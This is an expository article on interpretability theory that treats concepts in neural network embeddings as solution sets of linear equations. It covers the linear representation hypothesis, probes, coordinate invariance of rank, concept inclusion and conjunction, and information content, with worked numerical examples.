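# Concepts as affine subspaces: representing categories in neural network embeddings by linear equations

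## Embedding spaces, linear equations and the linear representation hypothesis

A neural network represents each input, such as a word, picture or sound, as a list of d numbers, which marks a point in a d-dimensional space. The most common view is that a human concept such as "red" or "plural" corresponds to a direction in this space, along which inputs become more red or more plural. A more general proposal is that a concept corresponds to all the points that satisfy certain linear equations, written together as Ax = b. These points form an affine subspace, a flat set (a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart) that need not pass through the origin. The number of independent equations, called the rank, measures how specific the concept is under this proposal, because each additional independent equation rules out more points.

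### Embeddings

The list of numbers is called an embedding, and the space it lies in is the embedding space. A language model has several kinds of embedding. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of d numbers for each token in a table. This token embedding is the same whether "bank" appears in a sentence about rivers or one about money. Each layer of the model then adds to the vector something computed from the current vectors, including those of neighbouring words, so after a few layers the vector for "bank" depends on the sentence around it. These intermediate vectors are called hidden activations, and the running total that the layers read from and add to is called the residual stream.

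The model's last step is to turn a vector back into a word. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) describe this step with two sets of vectors in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The model maps the whole context x to an embedding vector λ(x), and it has an unembedding vector γ(y) for every word y it could produce. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where the dot product λ(x) · γ(y) is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A word such as "queen" can therefore have one vector as input, another as output, and a different hidden activation for every layer and every sentence in which it occurs.

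The width d has grown since early work on word vectors. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) uses word vectors of 80 to 1,600 entries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with d = 5,120 and 40 layers, and the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has d = 7,168 and 61 layers. V4.1-Flash also has a separate vision encoder, which turns image patches into vectors of 1,024 entries, and a small network of width 5,120 that connects the encoder to the language model. In V4, the residual stream consists of several parallel copies of width d, which the model mixes into a single vector of d entries before each layer. The embedding of an input therefore depends on where in the network it is taken.

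### Hyperplanes and half-spaces

A fixed vector w assigns a number, w · x, to every point x. In three dimensions with w = (1, 1, 1), the points (2, 0, 4) and (3, 1, 2) both get the number 6. All the points that get 6 form a plane perpendicular to w. In d dimensions, the points with w · x = 6 form a hyperplane, a flat set of dimension d − 1.

The inequality w · x > 6 defines a half-space, which contains all the points on one side of the hyperplane w · x = 6 and is much bigger than the hyperplane itself. A small enough step in any direction from a point in the half-space stays inside it, whereas any step that changes w · x leaves the hyperplane. A classifier that sorts inputs into "animal" and "not animal" by a threshold produces half-spaces, so the claim that animals satisfy an equation is much stronger than the claim that such a classifier can identify them.

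### Two ways to write an affine subspace

Two equations in three dimensions give two planes, and unless the planes are parallel they cross in a line:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 6

x₁ − x₂ = 2

In the form Ax = b, the constraint matrix A has the rows (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0), and the valuation b is (6, 2). Each row specifies a quantity that the equations fix, and the corresponding entry of b is its value.

The same line has a second description, by a starting point and a direction of travel. To find it, let one coordinate run free, say x₂ = q. The second equation then gives x₁ = q + 2, and the first gives x₃ = 6 − (q + 2) − q = 4 − 2q. Collecting terms,

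x = q(1, 1, −2) + (2, 0, 4).

This is the form x = Lq + c. The columns of L (here only one) are a basis for the directions in which a point can move without leaving the set, and the offset c is a point in the set. The equations make it easy to check whether a given point belongs to the set, while this form makes it easy to generate points that do. For example, q = 1 gives (3, 1, 2), whose entries sum to 6 and whose first two entries differ by 2.

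Converting back to equations requires vectors at right angles to every column of L. Here, a vector a qualifies if a₁ + a₂ − 2a₃ = 0, and both (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0) do. These become the rows of A, and their dot products with the offset give b = (6, 2). The vectors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) also qualify, and they lead to 2x₁ + x₃ = 8 and 2x₂ + x₃ = 4, which describe the same line. The offset could also be another point on the line, such as (3, 1, 2). These choices don't change the line itself, the span of the rows of A (the readout space) or the span of the columns of L.

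Counting equations takes some care. Suppose someone adds 2x₁ + x₃ = 8 to the original pair. It is the sum of the other two, so it excludes nothing, and the three equations still have rank 2. Had the addition been 2x₁ + x₃ = 9, the system would contradict itself and have no solutions at all. Whenever there is at least one solution,

dimension of the solution set = d − rank.

In three dimensions, the solution set is a plane when the rank is 1, a line when it is 2 and a single point when it is 3. The codimension of a solution set is d minus the dimension of the set, so it equals the rank.

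In a real model with 5,120-dimensional embeddings, one linear equation takes 5,121 numbers to write down and leaves a set of dimension 5,119. A basis for that set takes about 26 million numbers. Equations are therefore the shorter description when a concept fixes only a few quantities, while a basis is shorter when the concept leaves only a few directions free.

### Linear probes

Researchers usually find such quantities with a linear probe. They run the network on labelled inputs, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and record the vector x that each input produces at one layer. Without changing the network, they then fit a vector w and a number t so that w · x + t is positive for one class and negative for the other. For a numerical property, such as a city's latitude, they fit a regression. High accuracy on new examples means that the property is linearly decodable at that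 layer. Low accuracy does not show that the property is absent, because a more flexible decoder may still find it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes, across several languages.

### From word analogies to a hypothesis

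The idea that directions carry meaning owes much of its appeal to arithmetic on word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues trained a small language model on 320 million words of broadcast news and found that "apple" and "apples" differed by roughly the same vector as "car" and "cars". The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", was close to the vector for "queen". To test this at scale, they wrote 8,000 grammatical analogy questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?". For this example, they computed better − good + rough and chose the word whose vector pointed most nearly the same way. The best vectors, with 1,600 entries, gave the right word 39.6% of the time, and those with 80 entries 16.2%. Guessing would have scored a small fraction of one percent, so the regularity was real.

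The result drew so much attention because nobody had trained the vectors to do this. It also depended on the choice of questions. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on analogy tests, but Lee and colleagues recount that it scored below 30% on a larger benchmark with a wider range of relations.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the general claim its modern form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if each feature of the input has its own direction in activation space. If the features have strengths x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, …, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Only the step from features to vector has to be linear, so the features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. They also showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. The features'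 directions are then not quite perpendicular, so the features interfere with each other somewhat.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" then spread quickly. Lee and colleagues count five papers using it by the end of 2022, some of them about human and animal cognition, and 612 by December 2025. Victor Veitch, one of the people who have done most to make the hypothesis precise, called it "widely believed folk wisdom" in his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*. He said he had given up on asking whether it was true to work out what it meant.

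Park and colleagues found at least three meanings of the linear representation hypothesis in use. The first is that the differences between paired words (woman minus man, queen minus king) all lie along one line. The second is that a linear probe can measure a concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector to the model's activations, known as steering, changes a concept in the output without changing others. A small example in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that these claims differ, though people often treat them as one.

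Suppose a two-dimensional embedding stores how much a text is about cats along the arrow (1/2, √3/2) and how happy it is along (1, 0). The arrows are 60 degrees apart, so the dot product with the cat arrow doesn't measure cat content correctly. For example, a text with happiness 1 and no cats scores 1/2. The correct probe vector is (0, 2/√3), which is perpendicular to the happy arrow and has a different direction from the cat arrow. The texts with cat value 1 all lie on the horizontal line x₂ = √3/2, however happy or unhappy they are. This line is an affine subspace of rank 1. The probe vector gives its equation, the happy arrow is its basis, and the cat arrow is an offset.

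Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, express the same distinction in terms of coordinates. If one axis is stretched to twice its length, a displacement along that axis doubles, while a probe's weight on that axis must halve to keep the reading the same. Papers regularly use one in place of the other because both are lists of d numbers, but a change of coordinates acts on them in opposite ways. "Linear" also need not mean one-dimensional. Chris Olah, a co-author of the superposition paper, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition had conflated the claim that features are single directions with the claim that they combine by addition and grow by scaling. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper.

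### When the hypothesis is testable

How easily evidence can refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version. The claim that all features are directions is easy to refute, and researchers have done so with features such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. It is nearly impossible to refute the claim that some features are directions, because a defender can always reply that a given counterexample is not one of those features. In a survey published in September 2026, Lee and colleagues conclude that the question of whether the hypothesis is true has no definite answer as it stands. A claim becomes testable once we specify a model, a location in that model, a feature and a distribution of inputs.

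Whether a representation looks linear can depend on the dataset, the feature, the layer and the model. GloVe's score fell because the dataset changed. The effect of the feature is clearest in a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99% at the fourth layer. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but only the second was linear. The layer matters because the theoretical arguments for linear structure apply to a model's final layer, whereas experiments tend to find it most clearly in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The model matters too, and newer models keep replacing the ones that were tested.

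Their own definition takes the four items, a way to score errors and a tolerance as fixed. The feature is linearly represented if there are a matrix W and a vector t such that Wx + t predicts its value with an average error within the tolerance. That the model uses this representation is a separate claim, and testing it requires intervening on the activations and observing the output.

This definition makes the hypothesis falsifiable, but the researcher picks the tolerance, and the first half of the definition requires only a successful probe. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) warns that classes can be linearly separable even when no consistent direction moves an input from one class to another. The definition was meant to clarify what counts as a direction, but W can have many rows, so it also allows features that require several linear measurements at once.

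### Equations or a direction

A single direction gives one number per input, so it cannot represent a concept that fixes several quantities together. By itself, it also does not specify the value at which a quantity is fixed. In Ax = b, each row of A defines one quantity, and the matching entry of b gives its value.

There is also a mathematical reason to take the equations seriously, which is that their rank does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues point out that an invertible matrix can transform all the unembedding vectors, with a compensating matrix for the embeddings, and leave every output probability unchanged. Training acts on the vectors only through those probabilities, so it gives no grounds for preferring one such set of coordinates to another. Angles and lengths differ between them, but if x′ = Mx + s with M invertible, then Ax = b becomes AM⁻¹x′ = b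 + AM⁻¹s, which has the same number of independent equations. Yao and colleagues list rank, span and the containment of one subspace in another among the properties that every such change preserves, unlike the cosine between two concept vectors, which is widely used in the literature. They grant that a particular trained model has particular angles, but argue that someone has to show those angles recurring across training runs before drawing general conclusions from them.

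However, the richer description has more parameters to estimate. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a constraint matrix with 20 rows has 102,400 entries, while a direction has 5,120. Some concepts may also not be flat. What do we gain by treating a concept as a set of equations instead of one direction?

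## A concept as the solution set of linear equations

Equations are useful because they separate the quantity a concept is about from the value that quantity takes. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) base a formal definition of a concept on this separation. They use it to prove when data are enough to recover a concept, to examine image embeddings and to make a language model more truthful.

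They assume that every piece of data X, such as an image, comes from a point Z in a representation space through a function f, so that X = f(Z). The function can be as complicated as we like if it is differentiable and never maps two different points to the same X. Each X then comes from exactly one point, Z = f⁻¹(X). A network that turns images into embeddings works in this direction, from X to Z.

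They define a concept as a linear map, multiplication by a constraint matrix A with d columns and one row for each quantity of interest. A valuation is a vector b with one entry for each row of A. The image X satisfies the concept at valuation b when AZ = b.

The simplest case, called an atomic concept, has only one equation. The colour red is an example. The dot product a · Z measures how red an image is, where a is a fixed vector and Z is the image's embedding. For each number b, the equation a · Z = b defines a hyperplane containing the embeddings of all images with redness b. Changing b from 3 to 8 shifts the hyperplane without tilting it, so the hyperplanes for different values are parallel and never meet, as they should if an image has only one redness.

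"Red" is thus a variable, and a particular shade of red is one value of that variable. Rajendran and colleagues define a concept's dimension as its number of rows, so red has dimension 1, although each of its hyperplanes has dimension d − 1.

Earlier work on recovering the causes behind data usually tried to find all of them. Under this definition, Z does not have to list the true causes of an image, and a researcher who cares about five concepts can ignore everything else in a thousand-dimensional space. The drawback is that the definition does not restrict A, so any matrix counts as a concept, even one whose rows measure nothing a person would recognise. Only experiments can show whether a row of A can measure redness in a given network.

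### Small dark red objects

Rajendran and colleagues give "small dark red objects" as an example of a concept with two rows. One row measures redness and has a large value, while the other measures size and has a small value. They attach no numbers to it, so suppose that the embedding space has four dimensions and that

redness = z₁ + z₂

size = z₂ + z₃.

Let dark red mean a redness of 8, and small a size of 2. The constraint matrix A then has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the valuation b is (8, 2). Consider three images with these embeddings:

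P = (7, 1, 1, 5)

Q = (5, 3, 1, 5)

R = (6.5, 1, 1.5, −2)

P has redness 7 + 1 = 8 and size 1 + 1 = 2, so it satisfies the concept. Q also has redness 8, but its size is 4, so it represents a dark red object that is too big. R, with redness 7.5 and size 2.5, narrowly misses both values, and the definition excludes it just as it would a large blue object.

To find the rest of the solution set, let z₂ = q₁ and z₄ = q₂ run free. The equations then give

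Z = (8, 0, 2, 0) + q₁(−1, 1, −1, 0) + q₂(0, 0, 0, 1).

This is a plane in four-dimensional space, and P is the point with q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 5. The entry z₄ appears in neither equation, so it could record something irrelevant to the concept, such as where in the picture the object is. The other, less obvious free direction raises z₂ by 1 while lowering z₁ and z₃ by 1, which changes three of the four entries but leaves redness and size as they were. Looking at the entries one at a time would therefore give the wrong idea of what the concept fixes.

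In ordinary speech, "dark red" covers a range of shades, and "small" covers a range of sizes. Under the definition, each combination of shade and size is a separate valuation with its own plane. To get the everyday category, we would have to join many parallel planes or use inequalities such as redness > 7 and size < 3. Either way, the result is a four-dimensional region.

### Noisy labels

It seems wrong to exclude R, because people who sort images can't judge redness that precisely. Also, if embeddings are spread continuously over the space, the probability that a random one lies exactly on a given plane is zero. Keeping only the images that satisfy the equations exactly would therefore leave an empty dataset, and conditioning on an event of probability zero is mathematically delicate.

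Rajendran and colleagues therefore model how a person might collect the data. The person starts from a base collection of images, whose embeddings have the probability density p(Z). For each image, they judge the redness with some error ε, so the judged redness is a · Z + ε, and they keep the image if the judgement comes out at b. If the error has a density q that is symmetric around zero, Bayes' rule gives the density of the images they keep:

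p_C(Z) ∝ p(Z) q(b − a · Z).

A concept with several rows has a separate error for each, and the densities multiply:

p_C(Z) ∝ p(Z) ∏ₖ q((AZ − b)ₖ).

This is the concept conditional distribution. The term (AZ − b)ₖ is how far an image is from the kth value, and q converts that difference into a weight.

For Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the weight is proportional to exp(−miss²/2σ²). With σ = 0.5 and the weights scaled so that a perfect match gets 1, P has weight 1. R misses both values by 0.5, so its weight is exp(−0.5) × exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.37, and an image like R is a little over a third as likely to get into the dataset as one like P. Q misses the size by 2, so its weight is exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003. If images like Q and P are equally common in the base collection, about one like Q gets in for every 3,000 like P. The filter now selects a slab with soft edges around the plane. The slab thins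 towards the plane as σ shrinks, and the filter gradually stops having any effect as σ grows.

The result also depends on the base collection. Suppose that redness in the base collection is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, independently of size. Images with redness 7.5 are then more common than images with redness 8.5, so the filter wrongly admits more of them, and the average redness in the filtered dataset is about 7.8 instead of 8. A researcher who uses the mean of these examples as the offset will place the plane at a slightly lower redness than intended.

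Filtering also preserves correlations. If most dark red things in the base collection are cherries, most images in the dataset filtered for dark red will show cherries. An intervention that repainted every object dark red and changed nothing else would also produce dark red cars and dogs. Most of the recent proofs about recovering hidden factors had relied on interventions. Rajendran and colleagues chose filtering because filtered data are often easier to obtain, and because some concepts, such as psychological traits, cannot be manipulated directly.

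If the equations must hold exactly, we can replace the size equation with redness − size = 6 and keep the same plane, but with noise, the choice of equations matters. R has a redness of 7.5 and a redness − size of 5, so it misses the two equations by 0.5 and 1, and its weight falls from 0.37 to 0.08. The concept conditional distribution therefore depends on which quantities people judge, as well as on the solution set.

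*From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) offers another way to make membership in a concept a matter of degree. It builds on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's idea that a concept is a convex region, in which any point between two instances is also an instance. Affine subspaces are convex, but so are balls and half-spaces. In the paper's fuzzy version, a point at distance d from a set of clear instances belongs to the concept to the degree exp(−d²/2σ²). The set of clear instances can be a thick region, so every shade of dark red can belong fully.

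The formula resembles the Gaussian weight above, but it uses distance from the plane, whereas Rajendran and colleagues use the differences between the measurements and their required values. A fourth image, S = (7, 1.5, 1, −2), has redness 8.5 and size 2.5. R and S both miss each required value by 0.5, so both have a Gaussian weight of 0.37. But S is about 0.41 from the plane, while R is about 0.71 from it. If the plane is the set of clear instances, S belongs to the fuzzy concept to a greater degree.

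### Two meanings of "concept subspace"

The term "concept subspace" has two nearly opposite meanings in the literature. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, use it for the part of the embedding space from which a classifier can decode a concept's labels, such as the profession of the person in a short biography. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) similarly divides the space into a concept subspace, which holds all the information about a concept such as whether a verb is singular or plural, and its orthogonal complement. In terms of Ax = b, this concept subspace is the readout space, the span of the rows of A, and moving within it changes the concept's value.

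Other researchers use "concept" to mean the set of points that its instances occupy. *Entity Embeddings with Conceptual Subspaces as a Basis for Plausible Reasoning* (2016) requires all entities of one type to lie in a common subspace. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a test of methods for finding concepts in language models, represents a concept such as "animals" as the set of points Lq + c, where q varies, and checks whether points from this set make a model write about animals. Such a set is the solution set of linear equations, and moving within it changes the instance but not the concept's value.

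The solution set is perpendicular to the readout space, so it has fewer dimensions when the readout space has more. In the four-dimensional example, "dark red" alone has a one-dimensional readout space and a three-dimensional solution set, and adding "small" makes both two-dimensional.

A "higher-dimensional" concept therefore fixes more quantities if "dimension" refers to the readout space, and fewer if it refers to the solution set. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a concept with 20 independent equations has a solution set of dimension 5,100. The word "rank" is ambiguous in the same way. Appapogu and colleagues use it for the dimension of the set that the instances fill, so a rank-20 subspace in their sense would take 5,100 equations to describe.

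The two meanings are especially easy to confuse because one concept's readout space can lie among the directions that another concept leaves free. The difference between a dog and a cat does not affect whether something is an animal, so it should lie within the solution set for "animal". But a classifier needs that difference to tell which animal something is. One method that Appapogu and colleagues test uses this by training a linear probe to tell animals apart. It takes the main directions of the probe's weights as the columns of L and the average embedding of the animal examples as the offset.

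In practice, the readout space and the solution set may not be unique. Suppose z₄ happened to equal z₁ + z₂ in every image. Then the equation z₄ = 8 would identify the dark red images just as well as z₁ + z₂ = 8, even though the two equations define different hyperplanes.

Naowarat and colleagues found redundancy of this kind in BERT, an older language model from Google. They looked for gender in embeddings of short biographies using logistic regression and LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept from embeddings. Both methods found a subspace from which a classifier could decode gender as accurately as from the whole embedding. After the researchers removed the LEACE subspace, a new classifier did little better than always guessing the more common gender, but removing the logistic regression subspace left substantial information about gender. Accurate decoding therefore does not show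 that A contains every row that carries the concept.

### Changing coordinates

Rajendran and colleagues point out that nobody observes the space of Z directly, so its coordinates are as arbitrary as those of a language model's final layer. As before, replacing every Z with Z′ = TZ, for an invertible matrix T, turns the constraint matrix A into AT⁻¹.

For the small dark red objects, we can choose T so that the first two new coordinates are redness and size:

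Z′ = (z₁ + z₂, z₂ + z₃, z₃, z₄).

P becomes (8, 2, 1, 5), Q becomes (8, 4, 1, 5) and R becomes (7.5, 2.5, 1.5, −2). The rows of AT⁻¹ are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), so the concept is now z₁′ = 8 and z₂′ = 2. As before, only P satisfies both equations. The rank is still 2, and the plane of small dark red objects still lies inside the hyperplane of dark red objects.

The angle between the two rows, however, has gone from 60 to 90 degrees. The network seems to represent redness and size as related quantities in the old coordinates and as unrelated ones in the new, although the images haven't changed. The distance from S to the plane has also gone from 0.41 to 0.71, so S's degree of membership in the fuzzy concept falls. Its weight in the concept conditional distribution, relative to that of P, is still 0.37, because S misses redness and size by the same amounts as before.

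Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on two small image classifiers by multiplying the embeddings by an invertible matrix and adjusting the next layer to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same. In the network that classified handwritten digits, though, the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings shifted by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. On average, only 72% of the images on either list were on both. In the other network, which classified small colour photographs, the cosine similarities shifted by only 0.05, but the neighbour lists overlapped about as much.

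Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, study linear properties of language models, such as the vector from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". They prove that, under suitable conditions, if one model has such a property, so does every other model that gives the same next-word probabilities.

The same example shows the problem with using the row that measures a concept as the displacement that changes it. Adding the redness row (1, 1, 0, 0) to P raises its redness by 2 but also its size by 1. Adding (1, 0, 0, 0) raises the redness by 1 and leaves the size alone. Changing to the new coordinates multiplies the row by T⁻¹, which gives (1, 0, 0, 0), but multiplies a displacement by T, so the displacement (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (2, 1, 0, 0).

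In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used these two rules to transfer probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between three language models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They first fitted linear maps between the models' embedding spaces using neutral text. The transferred probes achieved 81–91% of the above-chance accuracy of the receiving model's own probes. The steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes kept of their accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only three comparisons were conclusive by the paper's preset criteria. It is therefore too early to conclude that probes transfer between models better than steering vectors do.

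Yao and colleagues' clearest example of a property that depends on coordinates comes from attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words to draw on. Attention compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by taking dot products. In its basic form, we can multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the matching inverse transpose without changing any of these dot products, but the angles between keys can change. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarities, so it could discard different words in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

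How freely we can change coordinates depends on where in the network we look. Yao and colleagues note that this rewriting leaves the residual stream unchanged, so it gives no reason to distrust angles measured there. Other changes of coordinates, such as the one Park and colleagues describe for a model's final step, might give such a reason.

Rank stays the same under every invertible change of coordinates only if it means the exact number of independent equations. Real embeddings never satisfy equations perfectly, so researchers often estimate rank by counting the directions in which the embeddings vary by more than some threshold. Suppose the redness of a set of images varies by 0.5 and the threshold is 1, so redness counts as fixed. If the redness axis is stretched tenfold, redness varies by 5 and its equation is no longer counted. Yao and colleagues find that rank estimated with a fixed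 threshold stays the same only under changes that preserve all distances, such as rotations and shifts. If the threshold is relative to the overall variation, the estimate also stays the same under uniform scaling, but not when a single axis is stretched.

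## Rank as a measure of how specific a concept is

Exact rank does not depend on the choice of coordinates, which makes it a natural candidate for measuring how specific a concept is. The best argument for this use is the theorem that if all of one concept's instances also belong to another concept, but not vice versa, the narrower concept has the higher rank.

### When one concept contains another

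Let the narrower concept be Ax = b, with at least one solution, and the broader one Cx = e. The matrix [A|b] is A with b attached as an extra column, so each row holds a complete equation. The solution set of Ax = b lies inside that of Cx = e exactly when every row of [C|e] is a linear combination of the rows of [A|b].

One direction of the proof is immediate, because a point that satisfies a set of linear equations also satisfies every linear combination of them. For the other direction, suppose that every solution of Ax = b also satisfies c · x = t, one of the broader concept's equations. Take a solution x₀ and any free direction v, meaning one in which a point can move without leaving the narrower set. Both x₀ and x₀ + v satisfy c · x = t, so c · v = 0. Since c is perpendicular to every free direction, it lies in the readout space of A and is therefore a linear combination of A's rows.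 The same combination of the values in b equals c · x₀, which is t.

The proof starts from a solution x₀, so it applies only when the equations have one. The equations x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 contradict each other, so their solution set is empty. The empty set is contained in the solution set of x₂ = 5, but no linear combination of the two equations gives x₂ = 5.

The broader concept's readout space therefore lies inside the narrower concept's, so the broader concept's rank can't be higher. If the ranks are equal, the readout spaces coincide and the two solution sets are parallel. Since one solution set lies inside the other, they are the same set. So a strictly narrower concept has a higher rank.

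For an example, imagine a network with a four-dimensional embedding space in which

aliveness = x₁ + x₂

animality = x₂ + x₃

dogness = x₁ − x₂

size = x₄.

Suppose living things have an aliveness of 4, animals also have an animality of 3, and dogs also have a dogness of 2.

| Concept | Equations | Rank | Solution set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing | x₁ + x₂ = 4 | 1 | Three-dimensional |
| Animal | the same, and x₂ + x₃ = 3 | 2 | Plane |
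| Dog | the same, and x₁ − x₂ = 2 | 3 | Line (3, 1, 2, q) |

A small dog might be at (3, 1, 2, 1) and a big one at (3, 1, 2, 9). Cats, with a dogness of 0, lie on the parallel line (2, 2, 1, q). A toy dog at (1, −1, 4, 1) has the right animality and dogness but an aliveness of 0, so it lies outside all three sets. Fixing the size as well would leave a single point, of rank 4, which is the most specific concept possible in this space. In d dimensions, a chain of ever narrower concepts can have at most d + 1 members, from the whole space (rank 0) to a point (rank d).

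The criterion also identifies inclusions that aren't stated explicitly. Every dog satisfies x₁ = 3, because this equation is half the sum of the aliveness and dogness equations. No dog satisfies x₁ = 5, which has the same left-hand side but a different right-hand side. Some dogs satisfy x₄ = 1 and others don't, because no combination of the three rows gives (0, 0, 0, 1). A computer can test whether every dog satisfies a new equation by adding it to [A|b] and checking that the rank stays the same.

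Min, Raghavan and Szolovits (2020), in *TransINT*, prove an equivalent result for relations such as "is father of", as part of a system that enforces inclusion during training. They represent a relation by the difference between two people's embeddings, and the set of differences for "is father of" lies inside the set for "is parent of". They also show that the inclusion still holds when the equations are satisfied only approximately. Suppose a pair counts as father and child if its difference vector, projected onto the readout space for "father", lands within ε of the required point. Then its projection onto the smaller readout space for "parent" also lands within ε of its required point, because projecting a vector never makes it longer. Unlike the rank used here, their "rank" is lower for more specific relations, because it counts the equations that define the readout space itself. "Parent"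 therefore has a higher rank than "father".

### Combining concepts with "and"

To find the things that fall under two concepts at once, stack the two sets of equations. The readout space of the stacked system contains every combination of rows from both. Adding the two ranks would count any overlap twice, so

rank of the conjunction = rank of A + rank of C − dimension of the overlap of their readout spaces.

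"Animal" has rank 2 and "thing of size 9" has rank 1. Their readout spaces don't overlap, so "animal of size 9" has rank 2 + 1 = 3. Combining "animal" with "living thing of size 9", which has rank 2, gives the same set. The rank is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 because the two concepts share the aliveness equation. "Dog" and "cat" have the same readout space, so stacking their rows gives rank 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. But dogness can't be both 2 and 0, so the solution set is empty and d − rank doesn't give its dimension.

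Two concepts can only conflict if their readout spaces overlap. If a network measures roundness and squareness with two independent rows, some points in its embedding space satisfy the equations for both, even if no input ever produces such an embedding. Small errors in the rows can also hide a conflict. The equations x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 0 contradict each other, but if the second is estimated as x₁ + 0.01x₂ = 0, they have a solution at x₂ = −200, probably far from any real embedding. Checking for an empty solution set is therefore a poor practical test of whether two concepts exclude each other.

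Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) use the previous section's definition of a concept in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* and assume that all concepts draw their rows from a common pool of linearly independent atomic concepts. The overlap between two concepts is then the number of atomic concepts they share, and the rank of a conjunction is the number of different atomic concepts in it. "Or" and "not" are harder to handle, because the union of two planes and the region outside a plane usually aren't flat.

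### Rank and information content

A narrower concept has a higher rank, but the converse does not always hold. "Dog" has rank 3 and "thing of size 9" has rank 1, yet neither contains the other, since there are small dogs and large rocks. We might still want to call "dog" more specific, but that depends on how much each equation excludes, and rank measures only the number of equations.

WordNet, a database of English, connects concepts by "is a" links, and a natural way to compare concepts is to count the links between them. Resnik (2011), in *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, objects that a single link leads from "rabbit ears" to "television antenna" and another from "phytoplankton" to "living thing", although the second step is much bigger. If each link added one equation, rank would treat these steps as equal.

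Resnik instead proposed measuring how rare a concept is. If p is the probability that a noun in a text names an instance of the concept, its information content is −log₂ p bits, so halving p adds one bit. Resnik estimated p from a million words of American English, counting each occurrence of "dime" towards "dime", "coin", "cash" and every other concept above it. "Person" had 2.0 bits, or about a quarter of the nouns, and "health professional" had 8.8 bits, or about one noun in 460.

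Like rank, information content is zero for a concept that includes everything, and it never falls as a concept gets narrower. But the two measures can put two concepts in opposite orders when neither concept contains the other. A single equation that one case in a million satisfies has rank 1 and carries about 20 bits. If half of all cases satisfy each of three independent equations, an eighth satisfy all three, so together the equations have rank 3 but carry only 3 bits. An equation that every embedding satisfies adds 1 to the rank but carries no information.

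With continuous embeddings, these probabilities require a tolerance within which an equation counts as satisfied. If the embeddings are spread smoothly over the space, halving a small tolerance roughly halves the share that satisfy one equation and divides the share that satisfy r independent equations by about 2ʳ. Rank is therefore approximately the number of bits of information a concept gains each time the tolerance halves.

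In the example above, the concept with three equations starts 17 bits behind the concept with one, but gains two more bits than it each time the tolerance is halved. If the measured quantities are spread evenly, it becomes the rarer concept after nine halvings, when the tolerance is about 1/500 of what it was. So rank indicates which concept is more specific at very fine precision. People usually apply words like "dog" and "dark red" at coarse precision, where a concept with fewer equations can easily be the more specific one.

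Resnik tested information content on 28 pairs of nouns, such as "car" and "automobile" or "noon" and "string", that people had rated for similarity. The measure scored each pair by the information content of the most informative concept that included both words. Its scores correlated at 0.79 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.66 for counting links. In a repeat of the rating exercise, individuals' ratings correlated at 0.90 with the same averages. The test was small, and it isn't direct evidence about linear equations, since a network might use more equations for bigger steps. But it suggests that step-counting measures miss something that matters to people when they judge similarity.

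### Measuring rank with noisy data

Researchers don't know a concept's constraint matrix, so they have to estimate its rank from examples. One way is to collect the embeddings of n instances, subtract their mean and make the results the rows of an n × d matrix. The singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how much the instances vary along it. If a direction's singular value is zero, the instances don't vary along it, so they all satisfy the same linear equation. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of the data matrix and the dimension of the flat set that the instances fill, so the concept's rank is d minus this number.

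In practice, context and rounding errors shift each embedding slightly. With more than d examples, these shifts typically make every singular value positive. The data matrix then has full rank, so the method finds no equations for the concept and cannot distinguish a specific concept such as "dog" from one that includes everything.

The simplest remedy is to ignore small singular values. *Numerical Matrix Decomposition* (2021) defines the numerical rank of a matrix as the lowest rank of any matrix within a chosen tolerance of it, and shows that this equals the number of singular values above the tolerance.

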